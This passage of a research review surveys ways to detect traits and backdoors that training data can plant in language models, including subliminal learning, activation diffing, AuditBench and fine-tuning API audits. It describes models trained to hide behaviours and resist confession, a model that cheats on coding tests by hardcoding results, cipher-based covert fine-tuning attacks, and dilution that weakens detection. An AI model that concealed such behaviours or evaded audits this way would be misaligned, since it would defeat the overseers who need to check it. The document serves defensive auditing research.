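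OPRO was the only method tested without gradients, so the results don't show that gradients are necessary. A defender who scored "You love cats", "You love dogs" and so on through a long list of animals might well find the right one from log-probabilities alone. But this defender would already have done the hard part, which is guessing that the trait was a favourite animal.

### Datasets that transfer only under some training methods

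SALVE also identified the animal in datasets that had almost no effect on students. For example, it recovered the preference from number lists generated by teachers based on two Llama models, although standard training on those lists hardly changed the students. When Hu and colleagues changed the training method, the same datasets did pass on the preference, which suggests that these detections were not false alarms.

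A common alternative is to fine-tune a small test model on new data and see what happens. This test shows what the data does under one set of training choices, but the final training run may use others. A method that finds the trait in the data itself doesn't depend on those choices. It may reject some data that would have done no harm, but that usually wastes less than retraining a model.

### Diluted, steered and selected data

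A developer is more likely to receive a mixture than a dataset written entirely by one biased teacher, so Hu and colleagues replaced part of each number dataset with random numbers or with numbers from a teacher without the bias. As the biased share fell, the effect on students weakened and fewer SALVE runs named the animal. At least some runs still named it whenever the mixture clearly changed the student's preference. However, all the mixtures consisted of number lists. A real training set also contains conversations, code and much else, so a single description may capture the largest component and miss the trait.

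Mixing can also cause the opposite problem, as it did with the German-speaking backdoor described earlier, so checking both the final mixture and each supplier's data would be safer.

SALVE did much worse when the teacher's trait came from steering rather than a prompt. Only 22 of 108 runs produced a description that named the animal. In another 36, such a description was among the candidates, but the search selected one that fitted the data better. Hu and colleagues think this is because a prompt is a limited way to describe a change inside a model. The derivation also gives no reason to expect success in this case, since there was no hidden prompt to find.

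Even the figure of 22 is generous, because a run counted as a success if the animal's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the description. One success for dogs was a request for a sentence using the words dog, cat, owner, park and play. One for eagles repeated a list of birds that also included owls, falcons and hawks. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might not have picked the right animal from either.

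The last test used the preference data described in the previous section, with 25,000 pairs of answers selected for sycophancy and 25,000 for misalignment from a pool of 740,000. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five student models. One language model then made five guesses about the student's behaviour from the recovered description, and another judged whether any of them was right. For almost every student, at least one run produced a description that made the trait easy to guess. The descriptions from randomly chosen pairs were nearly always generic.

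The runs varied a lot. One description of the misalignment data began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI", which would alarm any auditor. One description of the sycophancy data, from a Llama model, consisted of a friend offering a good film. Some descriptions also contained invented details, including a digression about carbohydrates. A developer would need several runs and would have to judge which parts to believe.

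### Which model should score the data

The derivation assumes that the same model wrote and scored the data. If a different model wrote the data, the loss still splits into a constant and a divergence, but the divergence compares two different models. The best prompt is then the one that makes the scoring model behave most like the model that wrote the data, and it may describe that model's general habits instead of its trait.

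In subliminal learning through number lists, the students most at risk are close relatives of the teacher. A developer about to train such a student has its weights, so it can score the data with a model close to the teacher even if it doesn't know who wrote the data. The selected preference data can transfer a trait between unrelated models for different reasons, and SALVE worked on that data with several models that had played no part in the selection. A customer of a fine-tuning API would need the provider's help to run SALVE, because the provider has the relevant weights.

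Hu and colleagues tested open models with one to eight billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The traits they tested were simple and, in the main tests, always active. They also built each dataset to carry one particular trait, whereas somebody checking a real dataset wouldn't know whether it carried none, one or several. If there are several, one short description tends to capture only the strongest effect.

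### Predicting the trait from activations and gradients

A faster approach is to predict the effect of training from the model's internals. Wang and colleagues run the untrained model on the dataset, average its activations at the end of each example and add a multiple of that average to its activations while it answers test questions. If the answers shift towards pandas, they predict that training on the data would cause the same shift. For one model and dataset, this took about seven and a half minutes, compared with 42 for fine-tuning.

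| Trait tested in Qwen3-14B | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite animal: panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Favourite place: the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Favourite leader: Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Favourite place: New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The prediction for Reagan was in the right direction, but a developer relying on it would have expected a mild preference instead of an overwhelming one. The prediction for New York was in the wrong direction. However, training on ordinary data also made the model nearly stop naming the city, so the drop probably had little to do with the bias.

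The strength of the added activations matters too. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't yet trained the model may not know which strength to use. The developer would also have to think to ask about pandas, whereas SALVE needs no list of suspected traits. Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary data, which they expect to be harder.

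Hadley and Gultepe were less successful. They ran their two untrained models on biased and unbiased number lists, and found no trace of the animal in the difference between the average activations. When the teacher had been steered, Gemma's gradients pointed slightly towards the steering direction, and the signal was weaker in Llama. When the teacher's bias came from a prompt, they found no signal in the gradients either. Hadley and Gultepe add that they could recognise the weak signal only because they had the correct animal directions to compare it with.

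SALVE worked best on prompted teachers. It also relies on gradients, but it uses them to make thousands of small adjustments to a soft prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe averaged them once over the data. As with the failed search methods, how an investigator uses access seems to matter as much as having it.

### Training without finding the trait

A developer may not need to find the trait if it can train a model that doesn't pick it up. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, first posted July 2026) proposes a method based on the idea that datasets from different suppliers, collected for the same task, should teach the same skill but have different hidden side effects. The method fine-tunes a separate teacher on each supplier's data, starting each teacher from the same original model. The teachers then jointly write new answers to the training questions, and a fresh copy of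 the original model trains on those answers.

When the teachers write an answer, one of two rules combines their probabilities for each next token. The simpler rule takes the lowest probability any teacher gives each token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The stricter rule compares each teacher's probabilities with those of the original model, before the teachers were trained. If training raised a token's probability in every teacher, the rule applies the smallest increase, and if training lowered it in every teacher, the smallest decrease. If the probability rose in some teachers and fell in others, the rule keeps the original probability.

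Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. One supplier's teacher gives them 5%, 92% and 3%, and the other's gives them 15%, 5% and 80%. Something in the first supplier's data has strongly promoted the second token. The simpler rule takes the lower probability for each token, which gives 5%, 5% and 3%, and rescales these to about 38%, 38% and 23%. Because the teachers moved every token in opposite directions, the stricter rule restores the original 10%, 30% and 60%, which removes the first supplier's influence without anyone having to decide that it was unwanted.

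Narang and colleagues tested this on subliminal learning with two suppliers. Both datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number lists from a panda-loving teacher, and the other had lists from an eagle-loving teacher. The final student, trained with the stricter rule, ended 86% of its answers with the joke marker. It named pandas 5.2% of the time and eagles 19.6%, compared with 4.6% and 19.8% for the original model. In general, pooling the suppliers' data or averaging the weight changes kept the useful behaviour but also more of the unwanted effects.

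The developer has to fine-tune one teacher per supplier and needs the teachers' probabilities for every token they write, but it doesn't need their activations or gradients. Narang and colleagues also tried the combining step through APIs that return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. They used system prompts to give copies of GPT-3.5 different favourite animals. The copies named their favourites 64 to 75 percentage points more often than the original model did, and the stricter rule reduced this excess to 2.3 points. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the excess fell from 34–41 points to 1.5. The simpler rule often failed to produce an answer because the short lists of likely tokens had no tokens in common. These tests didn't involve fine-tuning, so they show only that the combining step can work with grey-box access.

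The defence works only if the developer knows which supplier each example came from, which takes a basic provenance record, and if more suppliers teach the useful skill than share any one unwanted trait. Choosing how many teachers must agree is difficult, because a strict rule blocks more unwanted traits but can also remove things the developer wants. In another experiment, three of four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice. A student trained on answers that all four teachers supported gave bad advice in 2 of 80 cases. When the agreement of three teachers was enough, the combined teachers gave it in 36 of 80. But when one of four suppliers hadn't taught the joke, the unanimous rule never produced it in 128 answers, while the three-teacher rule produced it in 104.

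Datasets from different companies can still have the same side effects. If the suppliers all generate their data with the same popular model, a trait of that model could appear in every dataset and survive the combining step. The same would happen if one attacker controlled several suppliers. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the defence against suppliers who adapt to it, or shown that independently collected datasets are different enough for it to work.

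### When every dataset has the same trait

Egan and colleagues deal with that case by treating an effect shared across datasets as a possible sign of a trait. They assume that one teacher wrote several datasets for different tasks. The teacher's trait should affect a student in much the same way whichever dataset the student trains on, while the skills the student learns should vary with the task. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same original model separately on each dataset, records how the weights changed, and looks for the direction of change that was most consistent across the datasets.

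Roughly, the method divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change. Suppose one direction represents general skill, with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25, and another represents the trait, with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill scores 10/25 = 0.4 and the trait scores 1/0.01 = 100. A trait can therefore stand out even when its average change is much smaller than the skill's, if that change varies little enough.

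Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on the ten tasks described earlier, using Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they computed the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's changes. With the right amount of subtraction, the animal preference disappeared and performance on the task held up. They also amplified the direction to find out what it meant. The model then mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about the capital of France, which revealed the trait without anyone having to guess it in advance. When they amplified the direction too far, the model produced nonsense.

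STIFLE needs a trial training run on every dataset, so it can't find the trait without some training. Those runs can be much smaller than the final one, and the developer can throw the resulting models away. It also requires the weights before and after each run, so a customer whose fine-tuning API gives access only to the finished model's outputs couldn't use it. The method always produces a direction, even when there is no trait, so somebody has to work out whether that direction is harmful. Egan and colleagues used the same instruction to create the trait in all ten tasks, which favours a method that looks for consistency. They haven't tested backdoors, whose effects might be much less consistent from one dataset to the next.

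## Does reading a model's internals find more than questioning it?

A developer that misses trait-carrying data before training can still examine the finished model, but two studies disagree on whether reading its internals finds more than questioning it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reported that an auditor who could read activations did far better than one who could only ask questions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that the best tools worked by questioning the model. Much of the conflict arises because the auditor in the first study could subtract an earlier version's activations from the suspect model's, while the auditor in *AuditBench* had only the suspect model.

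### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

Minder and colleagues run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they take the activations from the middle of each model and subtract. The average difference at token *j* is

*δ*ⱼ = average over texts *x* of [*h*ⱼ(*x*; fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(*x*; original)],

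where *h*ⱼ is the list of activations at that token.

Suppose a model had only three activations. On one text, the original gives (4, −2, 1) and the fine-tuned version gives (4.1, −2, 1.3), so the difference is (0.1, 0, 0.3). On another text, the difference is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.3). The average of the two differences is (0, 0.05, 0.3). Subtracting removes most of what depends on the text and averaging removes more, so what remains is mainly the shift that fine-tuning added to every text's activations.

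The researchers use a technique called Patchscope to read such a list of numbers as words. They give the model a prompt with a simple pattern (a word, an arrow, the same word again), insert the difference where the next word's activations would go, and see which tokens the model predicts. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the difference, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. They do this by adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

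One of the test models was a student model from Cloud and colleagues' experiments that preferred cats, though it had been trained only on lists of numbers. Patchscope's top prediction was an arrow, which came from the prompt's pattern. "Cat" was fifth, with a probability of about 0.3%, and "tiger" and "kitty" were ninth and tenth. Steering made the preference more obvious. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered student offered "a cozy cat coffee". An AI agent that saw these results identified the student's preference for cats without asking it any questions.

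Minder and colleagues tested 33 models, built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they concealed a secret word, and one was the cat-loving student. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had learned. With the activation results and five questions, it identified the broad objective in 91% of cases and got most of the details right in 30%. An agent with 50 questions and no activation results did so in 39% and 1% of cases. With the activation results and no questions, the agent identified the broad objective in 82% of cases and got most of the details right in 24%.

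The headline figures, more than twice as good on the broad objective and over 30 times better on details, are accurate, but the second depends on a very small denominator. One subliminal student is also too few to show how often the method would work on others. The researchers chose this student because it was the only public model of its kind with a reliable preference.

They also caution that the trace is probably so clear because every training example shares a topic, which teaches the model to lean towards that topic all the time. When they swapped in the original model's activations along the direction of the difference, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested this way also got better at predicting ordinary text.

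Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 about the false facts made it much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. One small Llama model lost nearly all of the trace with just the 4,000 unrelated documents, though it also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. Real training sets are usually mixed, so Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models make detection look easier than it is.

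### AuditBench and the tools that ask questions

The main AuditBench collection consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues put each behaviour into four models, training two on example conversations and two on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method on half and a more effective one on the rest.

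The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success across the 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, with no chat format | 58.0% |
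| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty through the activations | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat, so their unusual formats helped only when another source supplied many good prompts.

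With such a tool, the agent had the model that favoured Anthropic staff write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and discovered the favouritism. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the milder training against confession. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

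The white-box tools steered the model's activations or translated them into words or labelled features. Among models with milder training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents but made little difference on those trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

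Having the models continue raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time on the group where white-box tools helped. But those models had learned their behaviour from documents, so they may have been producing text like their training documents. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

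### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tools well. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask for raw text completions, it never did. When it could supply the opening words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

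Misleading results can also waste the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to things they hadn't been trained to do, and the agent investigated those instead. Agents that read Petri's conversations questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents without them.

It is easier to recognise evidence of a known behaviour than to work out an unknown behaviour from evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features with readable labels, found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the agent investigating the model kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Similar features helped in another case, where the agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation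 in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it.

The gap is partly due to the agent's limitations, so a more capable agent might get more from the same white-box tools. It would presumably get more from questioning too, and AuditBench can't show which method would benefit more.

### Why the two studies disagree

The white-box tools in AuditBench examine only the suspect model. If its activations suggest the topic of AI regulation, the auditor still has to work out whether the original model's would too. The auditor can largely answer that by subtracting the original model's activations from the suspect model's.

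The tools also differed in how much control they gave the agent. The agent could guide the prompt-writing model with a hint and call it repeatedly. But three of the five white-box tools always returned readings from the same 50 generic questions, and the agent couldn't request readings on its own questions. This is a large disadvantage when a behaviour appears only in certain contexts.

The three best black-box tools don't need the weights, but they need more control over the input than most public chat services allow. A customer often can't supply the first words of the model's answer, remove the chat format or have the model write the user's next message. The chat-only condition, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as similar to what most APIs provide, scored 35.5%. The three tools scored higher, which is an argument for giving auditors a more flexible interface.

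AuditBench's conversation-trained models also learned from an equal mix of ordinary and unusual conversations, whereas most of the earlier study's models were trained without ordinary data mixed in. The earlier study graded a single description from 1 to 5, while AuditBench allowed ten guesses and didn't penalise wrong ones. The agents were based on different models too, so the difference between 91% and 58.0% is very weak evidence of whether white-box or black-box access is better.

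Having a second model to compare against is only part of the explanation. In the earlier study, each question went to both the original and the fine-tuned model, so even the chat-only agent could compare their answers, but it still did poorly. An auditor's success therefore also depends on what it can measure in the two models.

### Comparing probabilities

Diff Mining, introduced by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compares the two models' logits, the scores they give to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For token *v* after text *x*, the difference is

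Δᵥ(*x*) = ℓᵥ(*x*; fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(*x*; original).

With the recommended settings, the method examines 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. A model trained on documents about baking might slightly raise the score of "cake" even in a news story, although it would almost never write the word there. Someone reading samples would miss this, but the ranking can reveal it because "cake" would appear in many of the lists.

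The method can work with full log-probabilities instead of logits, and it doesn't require activations. Log-probabilities would produce the same lists because converting a model's logits into them subtracts the same number from every token at a given position, which doesn't affect which differences are largest. But many public APIs couldn't support the method as it stands, because they return log-probabilities for only a few likely tokens or for none.

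Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on models trained with varying amounts of unrelated text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to better guesses by an AI agent at every proportion, including when there was twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. The co-authors included Minder and Dumas, who had developed the activation method.

A harder test used a model with 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, however inappropriate. Diff Mining's top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another belief. Kocher and colleagues linked tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but that count is generous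 because they had the full list. An auditor who saw only the word "math" would struggle to guess that the model thought it should reassure users that maths can be difficult.

The choice of reference text also affected the results. Words for colours appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, matching a false belief about answers in Spanish. A backdoor with an unusual trigger could therefore be missing from the results if the reference text contains nothing similar.

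An earlier version of a model is useful even to an auditor who can only ask questions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the researchers read automated audits in which the auditor had the most information about the loyalty. In 20 conversations per model, they saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of those with models trained to be loyal. But they also saw apparently loyal answers in 70% of those with the smallest model before that training. Without this comparison, an auditor might have mistaken such answers for evidence of a planted loyalty.

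*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) reports a similar result for general differences between models. Having a language model describe how the models' outputs differed worked about as well as using sparse autoencoders, and its descriptions were usually more abstract.

### A rerun, and descriptions in whole sentences

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) independently reran part of the original comparison on three of the bad-advice models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They compared three ways of reading the difference in activations: the original method, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and the newest method, a natural language autoencoder. One part of the autoencoder describes activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations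 from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so nobody has to label examples.

| Bad advice the model learned | Original method | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Chat only, up to five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medical | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
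| Average grade out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three ways of reading the difference worked better than chat on every model, even though the agent using them asked the model no questions. This supports the original finding, but only for narrowly trained models like those in the first study. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to begin with a text's genre and format and mention finance only in passing, so the agent often mistook the format for the main point.

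Extra training on activation differences can improve these descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained an autoencoder for a Qwen model on versions that concealed a secret word, then tested it on versions with different words. The autoencoder named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2% before the extra training. For a Gemma model, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that all their measures improved early in training, but some auditing results could get worse if it continued.

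### Training a model to report what changed

An auditor can train a model to describe what fine-tuning did to it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of the same model. Each brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. The researchers used 4,660 of these versions to train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its hidden topic when asked, and tested it on the other 100.

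The adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.21 for asking the models directly and 1.38 for guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well with kinds of trigger it had not seen in training. This is some of the best evidence that access to the weights can reveal a backdoor's behaviour when nobody knows the trigger. But the test models were made in almost exactly the same way as those used in training, and an adapter trained to report topics was nearly useless for reporting news that a model had learned.

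Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the idea more general. They trained an adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with many kinds of behaviour, including backdoors and harmful role-play, then rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in their comparison. But AuditBench's own figure for its best query-based tool is 58.0%, so the lead might be only one point.

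Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on covert training attacks. They built nine models that behaved normally on readable text but complied with harmful requests written in cipher. The adapter led to a correct description of the harmful behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The descriptions mentioned the compliance with harmful requests but not the cipher. On the model with 52 false beliefs, the adapter produced explicit acknowledgements of 16 behaviours, compared with two without it. These give an auditor more information than a list of suggestive words, but none included the overall aim of pleasing reward models.

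False alarms are a serious weakness. The adapter often makes a model report behaviours from the adapter's own training that the model doesn't have, especially when the auditor applies it to the original Llama. AuditBench doesn't measure this problem, because every model in it has something to find and wrong guesses aren't penalised. A developer screening mostly clean models might find the adapter much less useful than its score suggests. The developer also has to train a large set of example models for each base model, although using the finished adapter takes little compute.

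### How readily a model learns a behaviour

Another new method tests a model by training it a little. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a suspect model on obvious examples of a behaviour but let only a small, random share of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer adjustable weights to start showing it everywhere. The researchers measure

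*R* = (score after training a share *p* of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

For the larger models, these are the weights of a LoRA adapter. An *R* near 1 at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there.

They first tested this on models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said nobody would review their answers. Ten existing questioning techniques, half of which supplied the start of the answer, couldn't distinguish these models from well-behaved ones. Training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviours. The researchers had selected those seven because their behaviours were relatively clear.

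The method can work without a clean version of the same model, because the auditor can compare how easily one model learns different behaviours. For example, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it couldn't have run. With 5% of the adapter trained, *R* was 0.64 for that behaviour. It was 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model.

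To use the method, an auditor has to guess the behaviour first and write examples of it. The method doesn't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. They suggest that providers could offer the method through a fine-tuning API, so that outsiders could use it without the weights.

### When the earlier version isn't clean

Many of these methods need an earlier version of the model that doesn't have the unwanted behaviour. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, every later version may contain the same backdoor, and subtracting one from another would remove much of the evidence. Anyone comparing versions would need one saved before training on the poisoned data, or a comparable model trained without it.

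Shenoy and colleagues measured how much less their adapter reveals about a behaviour when the starting model it is trained on already has that behaviour. For two AuditBench behaviours, models with the adapter described the behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when they had acquired it after the adapter was trained. When the starting model already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, compared with 0% without an adapter.

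The earlier version can be older than the one immediately before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues repeated some tests with the model from before chat training, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. Their agent did about as well as before on five sets of false facts in two model families. But training that greatly changes a model can make some tools useless. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could reuse a Qwen autoencoder on lightly fine-tuned versions, but not on a coding version trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

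An outside auditor might therefore learn more from full log-probabilities for two versions of a model than from the weights of one, even though people usually consider weights deeper access. For a closed model, the developer has to supply the earlier version, and an auditor who suspects the developer also needs evidence that training started from that version.

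## What fine-tuning APIs give customers and providers

A company that runs a fine-tuning API has the model from before and after fine-tuning, along with the training data. The customer chose that data but sees far less of how it changed the model.

### Who sees what

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, explains how such a service works. The customer collects examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give, and uploads them in a file. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer picks a model, and OpenAI trains a copy of it, which takes minutes or hours. The customer then gets a name to use when sending prompts to the new model.

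| | The customer | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses it | Holds a copy |
| Original model | Can query it | Has the weights |
| Fine-tuned model | Can query it, and saved versions from the last three passes through the data | Has the weights |
| Use of the fine-tuned model | Sees what its own product sends and receives | Can log every prompt and answer |
| Other customers' jobs | Sees nothing | Can compare them |

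A customer can test what a dataset does by training a model on it. The customer can also ask the original model and each saved checkpoint the same questions to see roughly when a behaviour appeared, but can't compare activations before and after training or use gradients to screen the data.

The provider can read every line of a training file but may not know who wrote it or where the data came from. A customer who bought or downloaded the data may not know either, and could be the victim of an attack without realising it.

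Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy, so a hostile customer can't use it to plant a behaviour in the provider's main model. The people at risk are users of the customer's product, or anyone the customer wants to harm with the altered model. In a policy brief on earlier research, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

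### Why checks on single examples fall short

Providers check both the data and the finished model. Microsoft scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It tells the customer which category of harm caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI assesses each finished model across 13 safety categories, according to its *Direct preference optimization*, another customer guide. It also advises customers to run their own tests.

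*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi et al., 2024) and *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-tuning APIs* (Davies et al., 2025) showed that a dataset can make a model harmful even when each example passes a check on its own.

Checking training examples one at a time can't reveal a pattern spread across many of them. One answer that recommends a holiday in Lisbon is unremarkable, but 5,000 such answers would probably give a model a preference for Lisbon. A better filter for single examples wouldn't help, because each answer is harmless on its own. The provider has to examine the whole dataset or the model trained on it.

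### An auditing agent with most of the provider's view

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data from a fine-tuning job and let it query both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, decided how long to investigate and then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

They tested it on 13 models trained through OpenAI's API. Eight were hostile models copied from earlier research. These included a model with a backdoor, models that exchanged harmful messages in code, and a student model trained only on numbers from a misaligned teacher. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in most of the hostile datasets. The other five models were harmless but chosen to be difficult, including one trained on Kashmiri text and another on insecure code written for teaching. The agent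 audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of hostile models and 100 of harmless ones.

A provider has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless jobs.

| What the agent could use | Attacks caught with no false alarms | At a 1% false-alarm rate | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
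| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and a version of the test that the agent could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these plus a summary of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Asking questions alone was nearly useless, even though the agent could compare the two models' answers. Several hostile models looked fairly safe on the standard test and misbehaved only when the questions matched something in their training. The agent could work out what to ask by reading the training data. For instance, it learned a code from a few examples and then got the fine-tuned model to give harmful answers in that code. It also found the backdoor's trigger in the data and confirmed the trigger's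 effect.

When only 1% of the data was hostile, reading a handful of examples wasn't enough for the agent to catch the attack. It caught the attack after a second model had read and summarised the whole file.

The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. Letting the agent run code raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at a 5% rate. With 100 harmless audits, a 1% rate allows one false alarm, so one unusually high score among them can change the result. Even in 100 independent audits, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate above 5%, and these audits weren't independent because the agent audited the same five models repeatedly.

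Egler and colleagues had more success when they combined audits. Ten agents investigated each model using only the data and questions, and another agent read their reports and investigated further. This method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. One such audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a provider could afford ten per job.

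The agent never used the model's weights, although a provider has them. Egler and colleagues expect that probes and comparisons of the two models' internals would improve detection. They also expect attackers to adapt. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Looking beyond a single job

The agent caught subliminal learning least often. When it did, it was often reacting to suspicious wording in the prompts rather than to anything it had found in the numbers.

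A provider could have had better evidence than the agent, which saw only the student's training. The misaligned teacher that wrote the numbers was another of the eight hostile models, trained on insecure code through the same API, so OpenAI had also handled the teacher's training and answers. An agent that examines one job at a time can miss evidence spread across jobs, much as a filter that examines one example at a time can miss evidence spread across examples.

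Number lists mostly affect models closely related to the teacher that wrote them, so the lists that threaten a closed model will usually have come from that model's provider or a company that resells the provider's models. A provider that kept its models' answers could search uploaded files for them and, if it found a match, check the model that wrote the answers for unwanted traits. It would also know whether that model shares an initialisation with the one being fine-tuned.

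Nobody has tested this search on a commercial service. A match wouldn't be suspicious in itself, because OpenAI recommends training smaller models on the answers of larger ones, such as training GPT-4.1 mini on answers from GPT-4.1. One of OpenAI's main interfaces stores answers for only 30 days by default. The search also wouldn't find preference data that an attacker had selected with an unrelated open model, as in Aden-Ali and colleagues' experiments.

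Usage logs could reveal a backdoor that every earlier test missed. When somebody uses the trigger on a hosted model, the prompt and the harmful answer both pass through the provider's servers. Egler and colleagues left this kind of monitoring to later work because they wanted to stop hostile models before deployment. It can be hard to tell who sent a prompt, since one customer's product may serve thousands of people. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a partial solution from November 2026, which lets businesses that build on Gemini attach an anonymous label for each of their users. Google can then trace a violation to one user instead of blaming the whole account.

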